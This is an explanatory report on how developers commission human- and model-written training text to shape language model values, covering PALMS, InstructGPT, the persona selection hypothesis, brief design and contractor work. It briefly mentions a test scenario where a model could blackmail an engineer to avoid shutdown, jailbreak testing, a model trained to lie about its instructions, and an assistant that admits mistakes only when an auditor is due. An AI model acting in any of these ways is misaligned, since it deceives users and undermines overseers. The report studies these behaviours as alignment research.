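# Commissioning training data to shape a language model's values

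## What training text does to a model, and where the text comes from

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what comes next in a piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, much of it from the public web, and its behavior comes partly from that writing. A developer who wants the model to admit its mistakes can train it on unaltered web text and correct it afterwards, or can order new text in which somebody admits mistakes and train the model on that. Text made to order for a stated training purpose is commissioned data, whether a person or a program writes it. Does commissioning text give a developer more control over a model's values than scraping it does?

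A scraped corpus is text that developers collect in bulk from the web. It includes recipes, court judgments and insults, and nobody wrote or chose any of it to shape a model's values. Yet a model trained on it takes on "whichever values happen to be implicit" in the text, according to Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) worry in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that an assistant pieced together from many strangers' writing may "value things we never intended". Both groups want to redesign the training corpus, so they have a stake in the complaint, and a reader can accept that the problem exists while doubting their solution.

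Developers filter the text they collect. OpenAI, for example, filters its web text for quality and safety, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But filtering only removes text, and some of the conduct developers want is scarce in the text they start with. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, mention ease with being switched off and comfort with having no lasting memory. Few characters in books have either trait, so if a developer wants text that shows them, a person or a model has to write it.

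### How prediction turns into conduct

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty at each step is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The formula doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad, so a passage in which an engineer reports a fault counts in the same way as one in which the engineer hides it.

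A model needs more than grammar to keep the penalty low. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference, unaware that he is after the same job. A model predicts the rest of the story better if it tracks what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Similarly, the next post in a web forum argument depends on who is writing it and how that person tends to behave. A model that predicts such text well can produce many kinds of behavior, and the preceding text makes some more likely than others.

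A model has a disposition when it tends to act in a certain way across many situations, such as by admitting its own errors. A single apology is no evidence of a disposition, because a disposition is a matter of how often the model acts that way over many cases. For training data, a model's "values" are its dispositions that have moral or social weight, and using the word doesn't imply that the model has inner convictions. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what five companies have published about their models, Chalkidis (2025) calls "value" a weasel word often used to pass off narrow service goals as universal human values.

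### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, and each stage uses different material. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of training a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, so some figures are available for these stages.

| Stage | What the model learns from | In Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large body of text, one token at a time | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, with academic PDFs |
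| Midtraining | Selected text, by the same method, before the model learns to act as an assistant | 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example prompts with the responses the developer wants | Prompts and responses, including synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of responses, one of them marked better | Contrasting pairs of responses |
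| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, and a score for each answer the model itself writes | Problems with checkable answers, and prompts without them |

Pretraining and midtraining produce a base model, which continues text but has no settled role. The remaining stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Midtraining is loosely defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically smaller than the first and larger than the second. In Olmo 3, it was about one-sixtieth the size of pretraining.

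In reinforcement learning, unlike the other stages of training, the model writes the answers and the developer supplies only questions and a way to score the answers. A developer who wants to influence the model at this stage therefore buys prompts or judgements, and hardly any prose.

The training stage also doesn't determine where the text comes from. Somebody has to produce the example answers for SFT, but a developer doesn't have to pay for new ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes every prompt and response in its SFT mix from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation.

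### Four sources, and how they mix

The best-known source of training text is scraped web pages. OpenAI uses Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and runs its own crawler. Anthropic does too, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A scraped corpus can also include text written to order. Minder and colleagues started with a sample of about 500 billion tokens from the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. They gave a language model a constitution, or list of principles, and had it write short first-person comments in light of those principles. They added the comments to about one document in ten, which increased the size of the sample by 0.55%.

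A licensed or curated corpus consists of existing text that a developer selects, with permission or from the public domain. One example is the archives that OpenAI obtains through partnerships. This kind of corpus can also mix old and new writing. Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting books such as *Moby Dick* as the experience of somebody reading them, and they expect language models to do the rewriting.

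Contractor-written data is commissioned data that paid people write, usually through a vendor. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of the kind of work they do. The stated aim was skill at those tasks, so developers can commission text for purposes unrelated to values. Often the paid person does not write the whole text. Chalkidis describes annotators who compare, edit or label responses that a model has produced. An edited response is written partly by the model and partly by the person, while a person who only picks the better of two drafts contributes a judgement but no text.

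Synthetic data is training text that a language model generates. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models it uses to generate such text. People shape the text through the brief, which is the set of instructions for what a writer or a generating model should produce and which values the text must show. People can also supply the prompts. For their SFT data, Minder and colleagues took most of the prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and a chatbot, and had a model write new answers in line with their constitution.

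It is hard for outsiders to learn how much of each source goes into a leading commercial model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has headings for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled text, user data, synthetic data and "other sources", but none for commissioned text. OpenAI puts commissioned text under "other". Anthropic's entry under that heading for Claude Opus 5 mentions only acquired physical texts. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's system card for the earlier Claude 4 models, which listed data from labelling services and paid contractors. The difference does not show that Anthropic stopped paying writers. The form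 covers every stage of training, but the Commission does not require providers to give the exact mix of sources, so the public cannot tell how much commissioned text these models use or at which stage it enters.

### Purpose and authorship are separate

The word "commissioned" tends to suggest two separate properties: the text was made for training, and a human wrote it. A contractor's model answer has both. The machine-written comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* have only the first, and a novel has only the second. Chatbot output that somebody posts online and a crawler later picks up has neither. A developer can also give existing text a training purpose its writers never had by selecting it, for example by picking old essays because they are about honesty.

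The distinction between why a text was written and who wrote it determines what a comparison can show. Suppose a developer trains one model on contractors' answers and another on forum posts, and the first behaves better. The two sets of text differ in purpose, and probably in care, length and format too. Since people wrote both, the result can't show whether human authorship matters. To test that, the developer would have to give the same brief to people and to a language model and compare what each produced. Testing the effect of purpose would require keeping the kind of author fixed and comparing text written to the brief with text on the same subjects that people wrote for other reasons.

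Developers could save a good deal of money if training text works because of the purpose it was written for, regardless of who wrote it. They could then write one careful brief and have a model produce the text in volume. But if human writers contribute something a model can't, developers have to keep hiring them.

### What control over values means

"Control" needs a definition that somebody could test. Take a developer who commissions text in order to make a model admit its errors. The developer has control to the extent that four things hold, each of them judged against a model that had the same training without the commissioned text:

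1. The intended behaviour appears. On tasks like those in the data, the model admits errors more often.
2. The behaviour reaches situations that are not in the data. If the examples were all about arithmetic slips, the model also says so when it has deleted the wrong file. A test of this kind, on situations unlike the training data, is an out-of-distribution test.
3. The behaviour survives later training. The model still admits errors after the developer has trained it further, for instance to write better code.
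4. Little else changes. The model does not start apologising for correct answers, refuse harmless requests or lose skill at other work.

A dataset can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A model may learn only the surface form of an apology, which meets just the first requirement. Or the data may change the model deeply but also give it unintended traits, which fails to meet the fourth.

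*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows how to measure most of this. To test the intended behaviour, Minder and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which one of the four answers complies with their constitution. To test reach, they used moral dilemmas whose scenarios they had never targeted in training. To check for side effects, they measured general ability and needless refusals. They tested less thoroughly whether the behaviour survives later training, because post-training in the main runs used answers written to the same constitution, which would tend to reinforce the behaviour rather than wear it away. A comparison that kept the original answers from the public datasets comes closer to testing survival. They also measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. This is related to survival but different, because a jailbreak attacks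 a finished model, while later training alters the model itself.

The four requirements don't cover whether the developer chose good values. A company could have full control and use it badly. Chalkidis also found that developers often don't make clear who decided on a model's objectives.

The choice of source also depends on diversity, cost and the influence of whoever or whatever produces the text. A model trained on a narrow set of examples is less likely to apply a behaviour in other situations. Cost limits how much text a developer can order. Writers' views and habits can get into the text whether or not the brief calls for them, and so can the habits of a model used to generate it.

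### The character-selection hypothesis

Any commissioned set of training data covers a limited number of situations, and the developer hopes the model will also behave well in all the others. That hope might be reasonable if, as one hypothesis holds, a model learns a range of characters from text, and later training selects one of them and refines it into the assistant. Marks and colleagues call this hypothesis the persona selection model and credit the idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, both in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

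The mechanism is a kind of inference. Given a training example with prompt x and response y, Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would say y in reply to x. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, fine-tuning amounts to updating probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

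Two characters might start out equally probable, a candid one who admits a given mistake nine times in ten and an evasive one who does so three times in ten. One example of an admission raises the candid character's probability to 0.75, and a second, independent example raises it to 0.9. A candid character would presumably also mention a missed deadline or a doubtful source, so the model should become more likely to mention them too, although neither appeared in the examples.

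The last term in the formula also matters. A character that rarely appears in the pretraining text starts with a low probability and takes more post-training to bring out. This is why people are interested in putting good examples into the earlier stages, and why they worry about what a model may learn about AI from stories of villainous machines.

People who find the hypothesis useful still disagree about how far it goes. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) frames the prediction in a strong form, in which all of the assistant's behaviour should be explainable from the base model, and a weaker form, in which a lot of it should be. Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and they are unsure how complete the looser one is. They argue in the hypothesis's favour that post-training mostly draws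 out what a model can already do, and that reusing a ready-made character is simpler than building new machinery for pursuing goals. Game-playing programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone are evidence against it. They had no human examples, and so no characters to select from, which means that goal-directed behaviour can arise without characters. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, more of an assistant's conduct might come from it, and commissioned text might then explain less. Marks and colleagues had not noticed such a decline during 2025, though they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

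If the hypothesis is even roughly right, a buyer of training text should check what kind of character each reply implies, as well as whether the reply does its job. Marks and colleagues consider a model that must keep its operating instructions confidential. A developer could train it to reply that it does not know the instructions or that it cannot share them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and on this account a model that learns it also learns to be the sort of character who lies. A writer told only to protect the instructions could submit either reply.

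## Turning a value into a writing assignment

A developer who pays for text that shows a value has to give the writer more than the value's name. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, published an early procedure that runs from choosing topics to testing the trained model. Both worked at OpenAI, which funded the project, and they trained GPT-3, its main language model at the time. They developed the process while helping a customer who wanted the model to behave respectfully, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). Although GPT-3 and parts of the method are long out of date, the paper includes position statements, outlines, a style guide and sample answers, so a reader can follow a value from a policy statement to a finished paragraph.

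### The PALMS procedure

Solaiman and Dennison listed sensitive topics and chose eight categories: abuse and violence, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice, politics, relationships, sexual activity, and terrorism. For each category they wrote a position statement, a sentence or two on what the model should support or oppose, and gave their reasons. For example, they wrote that the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment, because giving medical advice without a licence may be illegal and promoting alternative medicine can be dangerous. They also wrote that it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective, because promoting one standard might reinforce unhealthy ideals.

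The researchers then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten targeted categories where the model had done badly at first, with questions such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The researchers checked and edited the answers to both sets to fit their positions.

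The researchers chose the number 70 after small experiments on the largest model, using samples they had written themselves. Punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 samples, so they started with 70. Because these are measures of form, the experiments suggest how many examples GPT-3 needed to learn a format, but not how many it needed to learn a value.

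A professional writer wrote the answers and, for each of the ten targeted questions, received an outline of what the answer should convey. The outline for the beauty question said that beauty is subjective and that people's preferences differ. The writer turned this into about 80 words on how standards vary between cultures and generations and how some people care more about personality than faces. Only the questions and answers went into training.

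An outline can be based on a misreading of the question. In one of the ten, somebody whose spouse had hit them asked how to cover the scar. The researchers treated this as a request for medical advice, so their outline called for referring the person to a licensed professional and not encouraging remedies such as essential oils. The writer instead addressed the person's safety, suggested confiding in someone they trusted and gave the number of a domestic violence hotline, without mentioning a doctor. The answer departs from the outline but fits the position statement on abuse, and it is surely the better reply.

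The style guide called for "encyclopedic" answers of 100 to 400 words, with no first person, anecdotes or contractions. But the answers ran from 40 to 340 words, and the one about the violent spouse contains a contraction. Style rules can limit what conduct the text shows, since an assistant that never uses the first person can't say "I got that wrong".

Solaiman and Dennison hired a professional writer after one of the researchers had written the first samples herself. The model trained on her samples produced substandard text, about as good as the samples. The researchers also noticed that it gave more biased answers, but did not investigate why. This anecdote favours using skilled writers, but people wrote both sets of samples, so it doesn't show whether people write better training text than models do.

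The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model went through the 80 texts twice. The largest model processed four texts per step, so it received only about 40 updates. Prediction errors on the questions counted one-tenth as much as errors on the answers, so the models mainly learned to write answers. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes. GPT-3's original training data was 570 gigabytes, nearly five million times as much.

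The last steps were to evaluate the models, look for weak categories and revise the data. Solaiman and Dennison revised the data once.

### The control arm

Fine-tuning on any well-written text might make a model's answers more polite or coherent. To check for this, Solaiman and Dennison trained a second set of models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. The snippets had the same spread of lengths as the commissioned answers, but nobody had chosen them for their stance. One is about the threat to swiftlets from demand for bird's nest soup, and another is about the early history of astronomy.

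Without these control models, an improvement over the original GPT-3 could have come from good prose alone. Comparing the models trained on the commissioned answers with those trained on the snippets helps separate the effect of the chosen values from the effect of good prose.

The separation is incomplete because only the commissioned texts were questions with answers, and the tests also consisted of questions. Some of the advantage might therefore come from practice at answering questions calmly, whatever positions the answers took. A stricter control would have used neutral answers by the same writer, and training a model on the 70 broad answers alone would have come fairly close. Solaiman and Dennison instead suggest adding a dataset written to express the opposite values.

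People wrote the text in both arms, so the comparison tests the effect of the text's purpose rather than its authorship. It supports the view that text written to show certain values changes a model more than good text written for other reasons, although the two arms also differed in format.

### What changed in the models

Solaiman and Dennison measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a program that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Among the largest models, the original GPT-3 had the highest average score and the model trained on commissioned answers had the lowest. The control model scored in between, so training on good prose seems to have helped somewhat, and training on the chosen values seems to have helped more. The program has known faults, such as flagging harmless mentions of identity groups, so the human ratings are better evidence.

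For those ratings, each model answered 40 test questions three times, five from each category. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position statement, without knowing which model had written it. The models trained on commissioned answers scored higher than the originals and the controls. The researchers published the control ratings only as charts, but they gave numbers for the other two groups at the largest model size.

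| Category | Original GPT-3 | After commissioned answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
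| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The average across categories rose from about 2.9 to 3.9. The gain was largest for human characteristics, and two of the five targeted questions that Solaiman and Dennison published are about beauty and likeability. None of the five is about sex or terrorism, where the gains were smallest. The model may have improved most where the examples were closest to the test, but this is a guess, because the other five targeted questions are unpublished and each figure in the table is based on only 15 answers.

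The retrained model did better on average but still gave some bad answers. One test question came from a child describing sexual abuse by a teacher. The original GPT-3 defended the teacher. The retrained model recognised the abuse and suggested telling the police or another adult, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice, which Solaiman and Dennison call "actively harmful".

Human ratings improved more for larger models. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, an open-source research group, said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI claims to have mitigated bias and toxicity in GPT-3* that the method seemed to work properly only above about 6 billion parameters. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was extrapolating from similar text in its pretraining data. That fits the character-selection hypothesis, since 80 answers are far too few to teach a model a moral outlook but might be enough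 to pick out one it has already learned. If they are right, a developer could use the method to support almost any position, good or bad, but it would work less well for cultures that rarely appear in the pretraining data.

General ability hardly changed. On most of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and trivia, the largest retrained model scored within about one percentage point of the original. Its biggest drop was in six-digit addition, from 78.6% to 76.6%.

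Some new biases appeared. The researchers had the models complete phrases about people of different genders, religions and races, and recorded the most common descriptive word. For Muslims, the largest model's top word was "Brotherhood" before retraining and "Heterosexual" after. For Jewish people, one of the smaller retrained models produced "Intelligence", a flattering stereotype, where other models in the comparison produced an insult or a reference to a tragedy. Another smaller retrained model still gave "Terrorism" for Muslims. A single top word is a crude measure (the largest retrained model's top word for men was "Computer"). Still, the results give buyers of training text a reason to test for associations that weren't in the brief.

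### What PALMS left untested

One contracted writer produced all the answers, so the study can't separate the effect of the brief from that of the writer's skill and habits. The positions also came from one cultural view. Solaiman and Dennison say they worked from a US perspective and were influenced by US law and industry priorities.

Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, considered the approach promising but raised concerns about who took part. Of the raters, 74% were white and 77% were between 25 and 44 years old. When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-3 to summarise part of Australia's firearms law, they got text warning about lost liberties. Commissioned answers based on US norms would be unlikely to fix that. They also say the process takes a lot of labour, time and money, while Solaiman and Dennison call it relatively cheap. Commissioning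 eighty answers certainly costs far less than retraining GPT-3, but the cost grows if every community needs its own positions, writers and raters.

Every test question concerned one of the eight sensitive categories, and nearly all the tests of values used the same question-and-answer form as the training data. Solaiman and Dennison report that 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set, which is some evidence that the behaviour carried over to new questions. They did not check whether the model had become evasive on ordinary subjects, for instance by calling settled facts subjective. They also did not train the models further to see whether the new behaviour lasted.

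### What later work changed

A model can also write the data, with a company's constitution as the brief. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic split its constitution into sections and had its model Claude write situations in which a user needs advice on a difficult problem. Claude then drafted replies and rewrote them using the relevant section. One such dataset held 3 million tokens, roughly a hundred times as much text as the PALMS answers.

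Training text has also begun to include reasons. Solaiman and Dennison recorded their reasons next to the position statements, but their style guide had no instruction to include them in the text. In the Anthropic dataset, the assistant explains why it recommends one course over another, because Kutasov and colleagues found that models learn better from reasons than from demonstrations alone.

Tests now differ more from the training data than they did in PALMS, whose models were only asked to write. Kutasov and colleagues trained on conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma. They then tested the model in invented situations where it faced one itself and could act, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

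Commissioned text can now take forms other than questions and answers. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) starts from a short "universe specification" describing a fact, rule or motivation, and uses it to generate documents of many types, on many subjects and for different audiences. The paper varies the amount of training on these documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.

The brief matters more at that volume. The PALMS writer could notice that an outline missed the point of a question about domestic violence and write a better answer, but a model given the same outline might repeat the error in thousands of texts before anybody read one.

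### The parts of a brief

A brief should begin with a position statement that somebody can check against a text. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) drew dozens of such statements from Anthropic's constitution for their experiments in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, and their rules are also useful for writing briefs. Each statement is a phrase of 10 to 25 words describing something visible in the assistant's reply. It must describe something an assistant could plausibly fail to do, which rules out "being good". Conditions such as "even when" stay in because they specify when the behaviour is difficult. One statement, for example, covers admitting mistakes honestly "without self-flagellation or apology spiraling".

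Their rules also forbid adding softeners such as "appropriately" unless the source requires them. That makes sense for an experiment on one value at a time. Their sample specification even requires the assistant to put its one value above everything else, including the user's requests. A developer making a product would need to use the edge cases to specify where the value stops applying.

Training a model on one value tends to change how closely it follows others. Liu and colleagues gave each model a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its choices followed a value. If the score was a before training and a′ afterwards, they measured a rise as (a′ − a) / (1 − a), the share of the gap between a and 1 that training closed. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as 0.33. They measured a fall as (a′ − a) / a, so −1 means the model stopped following the value altogether.

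In one set of runs, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses from public datasets, sorted by value. The average effect was 0.33 on the value they were training and 0.18, in one direction or the other, on each of the other values. The side effects were therefore more than half as large as the intended one, and the worst single case was −0.79. These figures are evidence about whether a developer can change one disposition and leave the rest alone, but they don't show the effects of commissioning or human authorship, because the researchers selected the pairs from existing text.

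The wording of a brief is also a poor guide to which other values training will change. Across their experiments, Liu and colleagues compared how similar two values were with how much training on one affected the other. The rank correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match) was 0.05 when they judged similarity from the written descriptions, and reached 0.45 when they judged it from a model's internal activity while it was showing each value. Even a careful author can't foresee the side effects by rereading the position statement, and needs to specify examples and then test the trained model.

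The other parts of a brief deal with problems that came up in PALMS. Reasons help a writer with questions the outline doesn't cover, and edge cases settle the most predictable of these in advance. Counterexamples show texts that look right but would teach something else. Acceptance criteria let someone other than the writer decide whether a text is good enough, which a style guide can't do if nobody enforces its word limits.

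### An invented brief

The brief below is an invented example. It is meant to teach the assistant to report its own mistakes even when nobody would notice them. A person or a model could write training data from it. The later sections on cost and testing also use it.

> The assistant tells the user about its own mistakes and what they affect, even when nobody would otherwise notice. People rely on work they have no time to check, and a hidden mistake spreads into whatever they build on it. The user bears the consequences, so the user should decide whether the mistake matters. If the assistant admits mistakes only when it expects discovery, the user can't take its silence as a sign that the work is sound. Describe a situation or request in up to 150 words, then write the assistant's reply in the first person, in 60 to 250 words. Choose ordinary work such as bookkeeping, translation, teaching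 or travel planning. Do not write about mistakes made with software tools, such as deleting the wrong file, because the developer is keeping those for the test. The text must show that the assistant made a mistake or had good grounds to suspect one, and nothing in the situation may suggest that the user was about to find it. The reply must name the mistake and its effect within the first three sentences, and correct it or tell the user what to do about it. It may contain only one apology and must not give fear of discovery as the assistant's reason. For example, a user asks for a summary of April's invoices, and the assistant begins: "Before I start on April, I need to correct March. I used February's exchange rate, so the total I gave you was £412 too high. The right total is £8,190. If you have already sent the old figure to your accountant, please replace it." It then summarises April.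 Do not submit replies in which the assistant warns of possible errors without naming one, corrects a mistake without mentioning it, or invents a mistake to seem honest. The assistant reports an error it finds in an earlier task even if today's request is unrelated, and adds a brief note about a mistake even if the user asked for no commentary. If it can't confirm a suspected mistake, it says what it suspects and how the user could check. It doesn't need to report a slip it fixed before the user saw or relied on the work. If the user wrongly accuses it of a mistake, it checks the work, says that the work is right and explains why. In one text out of five, the assistant has made no mistake and does the work without confessing to anything, so the requirements to show, name and correct a mistake don't apply. Two reviewers, working separately, must accept each text.

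The sixth criterion is included because replies that give the user the same information can imply different characters. An assistant might confess unprompted, or it might confess because an auditor is coming. A model trained on the second kind of reply might learn to keep quiet when no auditor is due, which is the situation this brief covers.

The texts without mistakes are included because a model trained only on examples containing confessions could learn to confess even when it had made no mistake. The one-in-five proportion is a guess, and a developer would adjust it after the first evaluation, much as Solaiman and Dennison added questions where their model was weak.

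## Hiring people to write the data

A developer with a finished brief can hire writers directly or use a vendor, a company that recruits writers, checks their work and pays them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in unusual detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. With about 40 contractors, they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows requests. More recent accounts come mainly from the workers. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. 凤凰网 published a Chinese version, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, later that year.

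### The production line

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. In 2026, platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier do much of the recruiting. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs and people with new advanced degrees. One of Dzieza's interviewees, Katya, had worked as a freelance journalist and then in content marketing. She reached Mercor through a LinkedIn post offering copywriting jobs, and a program called Melvin interviewed her about her résumé. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

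Candidates usually take a screening test. OpenAI's had four parts. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive and ranked model answers by quality, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on both. Candidates also wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, for which the researchers looked for an average score of 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers still made the final choice subjectively. A test like this favours people who already judge as the researchers do, which gives a developer some control before any training text is written.

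Screening can also be much lighter. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* advertises a job writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants submit a résumé, do a three-minute interview with an AI that tests their research and reasoning skills, and complete a short paid assessment. To hire writers for the mistake-reporting brief, a developer would need to add another test, such as a trial reply that shows whether the candidate can tell an honest correction from a show of humility.

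Contractors then receive guidelines, which are the working version of the brief. OpenAI's researchers amended guidelines that proved confusing and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team of contractors small partly to make this contact easier. OpenAI tested its models against different priorities from the ones it set for the training data. Contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they rated the finished models.

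Contractors in 2026 often know less about what they are making. Dzieza's interviewees knew their projects by code names and their customer only as "the client". People who don't know what a text is for will find it harder to spot a bad instruction like the one the PALMS writer spotted on the question about a violent spouse.

At the drafting stage, OpenAI's contractors wrote prompts as well as answers, because people rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. They invented some tasks themselves and based others on uses that prospective customers had described. They also wrote instructions with several worked examples each. The researchers could make several training items from one such instruction by sampling different examples, so the dataset contains fewer separate pieces of writing than its size suggests. Of the 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 came from contractors and the rest from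 customers.

The answers were short. Half of those written for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and the average was 38. Answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. Including OpenAI's validation examples, the 14,378 answers totaled about 620,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of the 3 million in the dataset that Claude wrote from Anthropic's constitution.

Finished drafts go to review. Antoine Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* lists the usual checks, which include automated tests, "gold" tasks whose correct result the vendor already knows, review by other contractors, and a final decision by the buyer. Rejected work may go back for revision, and the vendor can use the pattern of rejections to change its guidelines or decide who gets the next task. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an account of contract work in mathematics, other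 mathematicians on the platform must approve every question and answer.

Reviewers often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed on which of two answers was better 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test and used only for evaluation, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening didn't produce a more uniform group. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed 73% of the time. A checklist might produce more agreement than a general question about quality. But a rule that two people must accept every text, like the one in the mistake-reporting brief, could still lead to many rejections that reflect differences between reviewers more than the quality of the writing. It also costs more than OpenAI was willing to spend, since most of its comparisons had only one labeller.

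Most contractors are paid by the hour, but the advertised rate can be misleading. The mathematicians in Reboot's account got $50 an hour for writing and $25 for reviewing, and nothing for a question that the model answered too quickly. Reviewing made up half their tasks. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that the typical rate for law, medicine and finance work in December 2026 ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. In 2022, 17 of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey said the pay was fair. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that requirements grew during a project while pay and time limits shrank. The time one retail specialist was allowed for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Shrinking time limits encourage workers to take shortcuts.

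Projects can also end without notice. In Longreads, the screenwriter Fowler describes being hired and dismissed by four platforms on seven projects between February and April 2026. Such turnover makes it hard for writers to build the shared understanding of difficult cases that OpenAI's small team could develop in its chat room.

### What human-written answers did to behaviour

Ouyang and colleagues trained their models in three steps. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' answers, which produced an SFT model. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict these rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a contractor would prefer answer A to answer B:

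P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one answer scores a point higher than another, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers it is about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning made the SFT model more likely to produce answers with high scores. The finished InstructGPT models went through all three steps, so most of the published results show the combined effect of written answers and rankings.

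Training on the written answers alone made the model more helpful. Raters preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. But they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model 73% of the time, so the later training steps also helped a good deal.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether existing public data would have worked as well. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections that recast existing language tasks as instructions, using about a million examples from each, compared with fewer than 13,000 for the SFT model. Raters chose the FLAN model over the SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model 27%.

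This result is evidence that the purpose of the data matters, because text that people wrote for OpenAI's intended use beat a far larger amount of text made for other research. The researchers had no comparable set of answers written by a model, so they couldn't test whether human authorship mattered. The test also favoured the commissioned text. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, while public collections lean towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification. The raters judged how well an answer served the user, so their preferences are mainly evidence about helpfulness and style.

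The results on values were mixed. They compare GPT-3 with the finished InstructGPT models.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Invented facts, in tasks limited to a supplied text | Fell from 41% to 21% |
| Toxic text, when the prompt asked for respect | About 25% less |
| Toxic text, without that request | About the same |
| Toxic text, when the prompt asked for it | Much more |
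| Bias, on two sets of test sentences | No improvement |

The fall in invented facts is a real gain in truthfulness, although the rankings may account for some or all of it. The models also became better at producing whatever the prompt requested, so the toxicity results look more like obedience than respect. That fits the guidelines, which put helpfulness first. It also fits the training prompts, few of which raised a moral question. Contractors marked 0.9% of the prompts in the SFT data as sensitive and 0.3% as requests for a moral judgement.

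The only toxicity result for the written answers alone comes from the SFT model, which was the least toxic of the models tested. But raters also liked its text least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been producing very short or broken replies, which would rarely be toxic. InstructGPT therefore offers little evidence about whether human-written demonstrations can instil a value. To find out, a developer would have to train a model on demonstrations of that value and test it.

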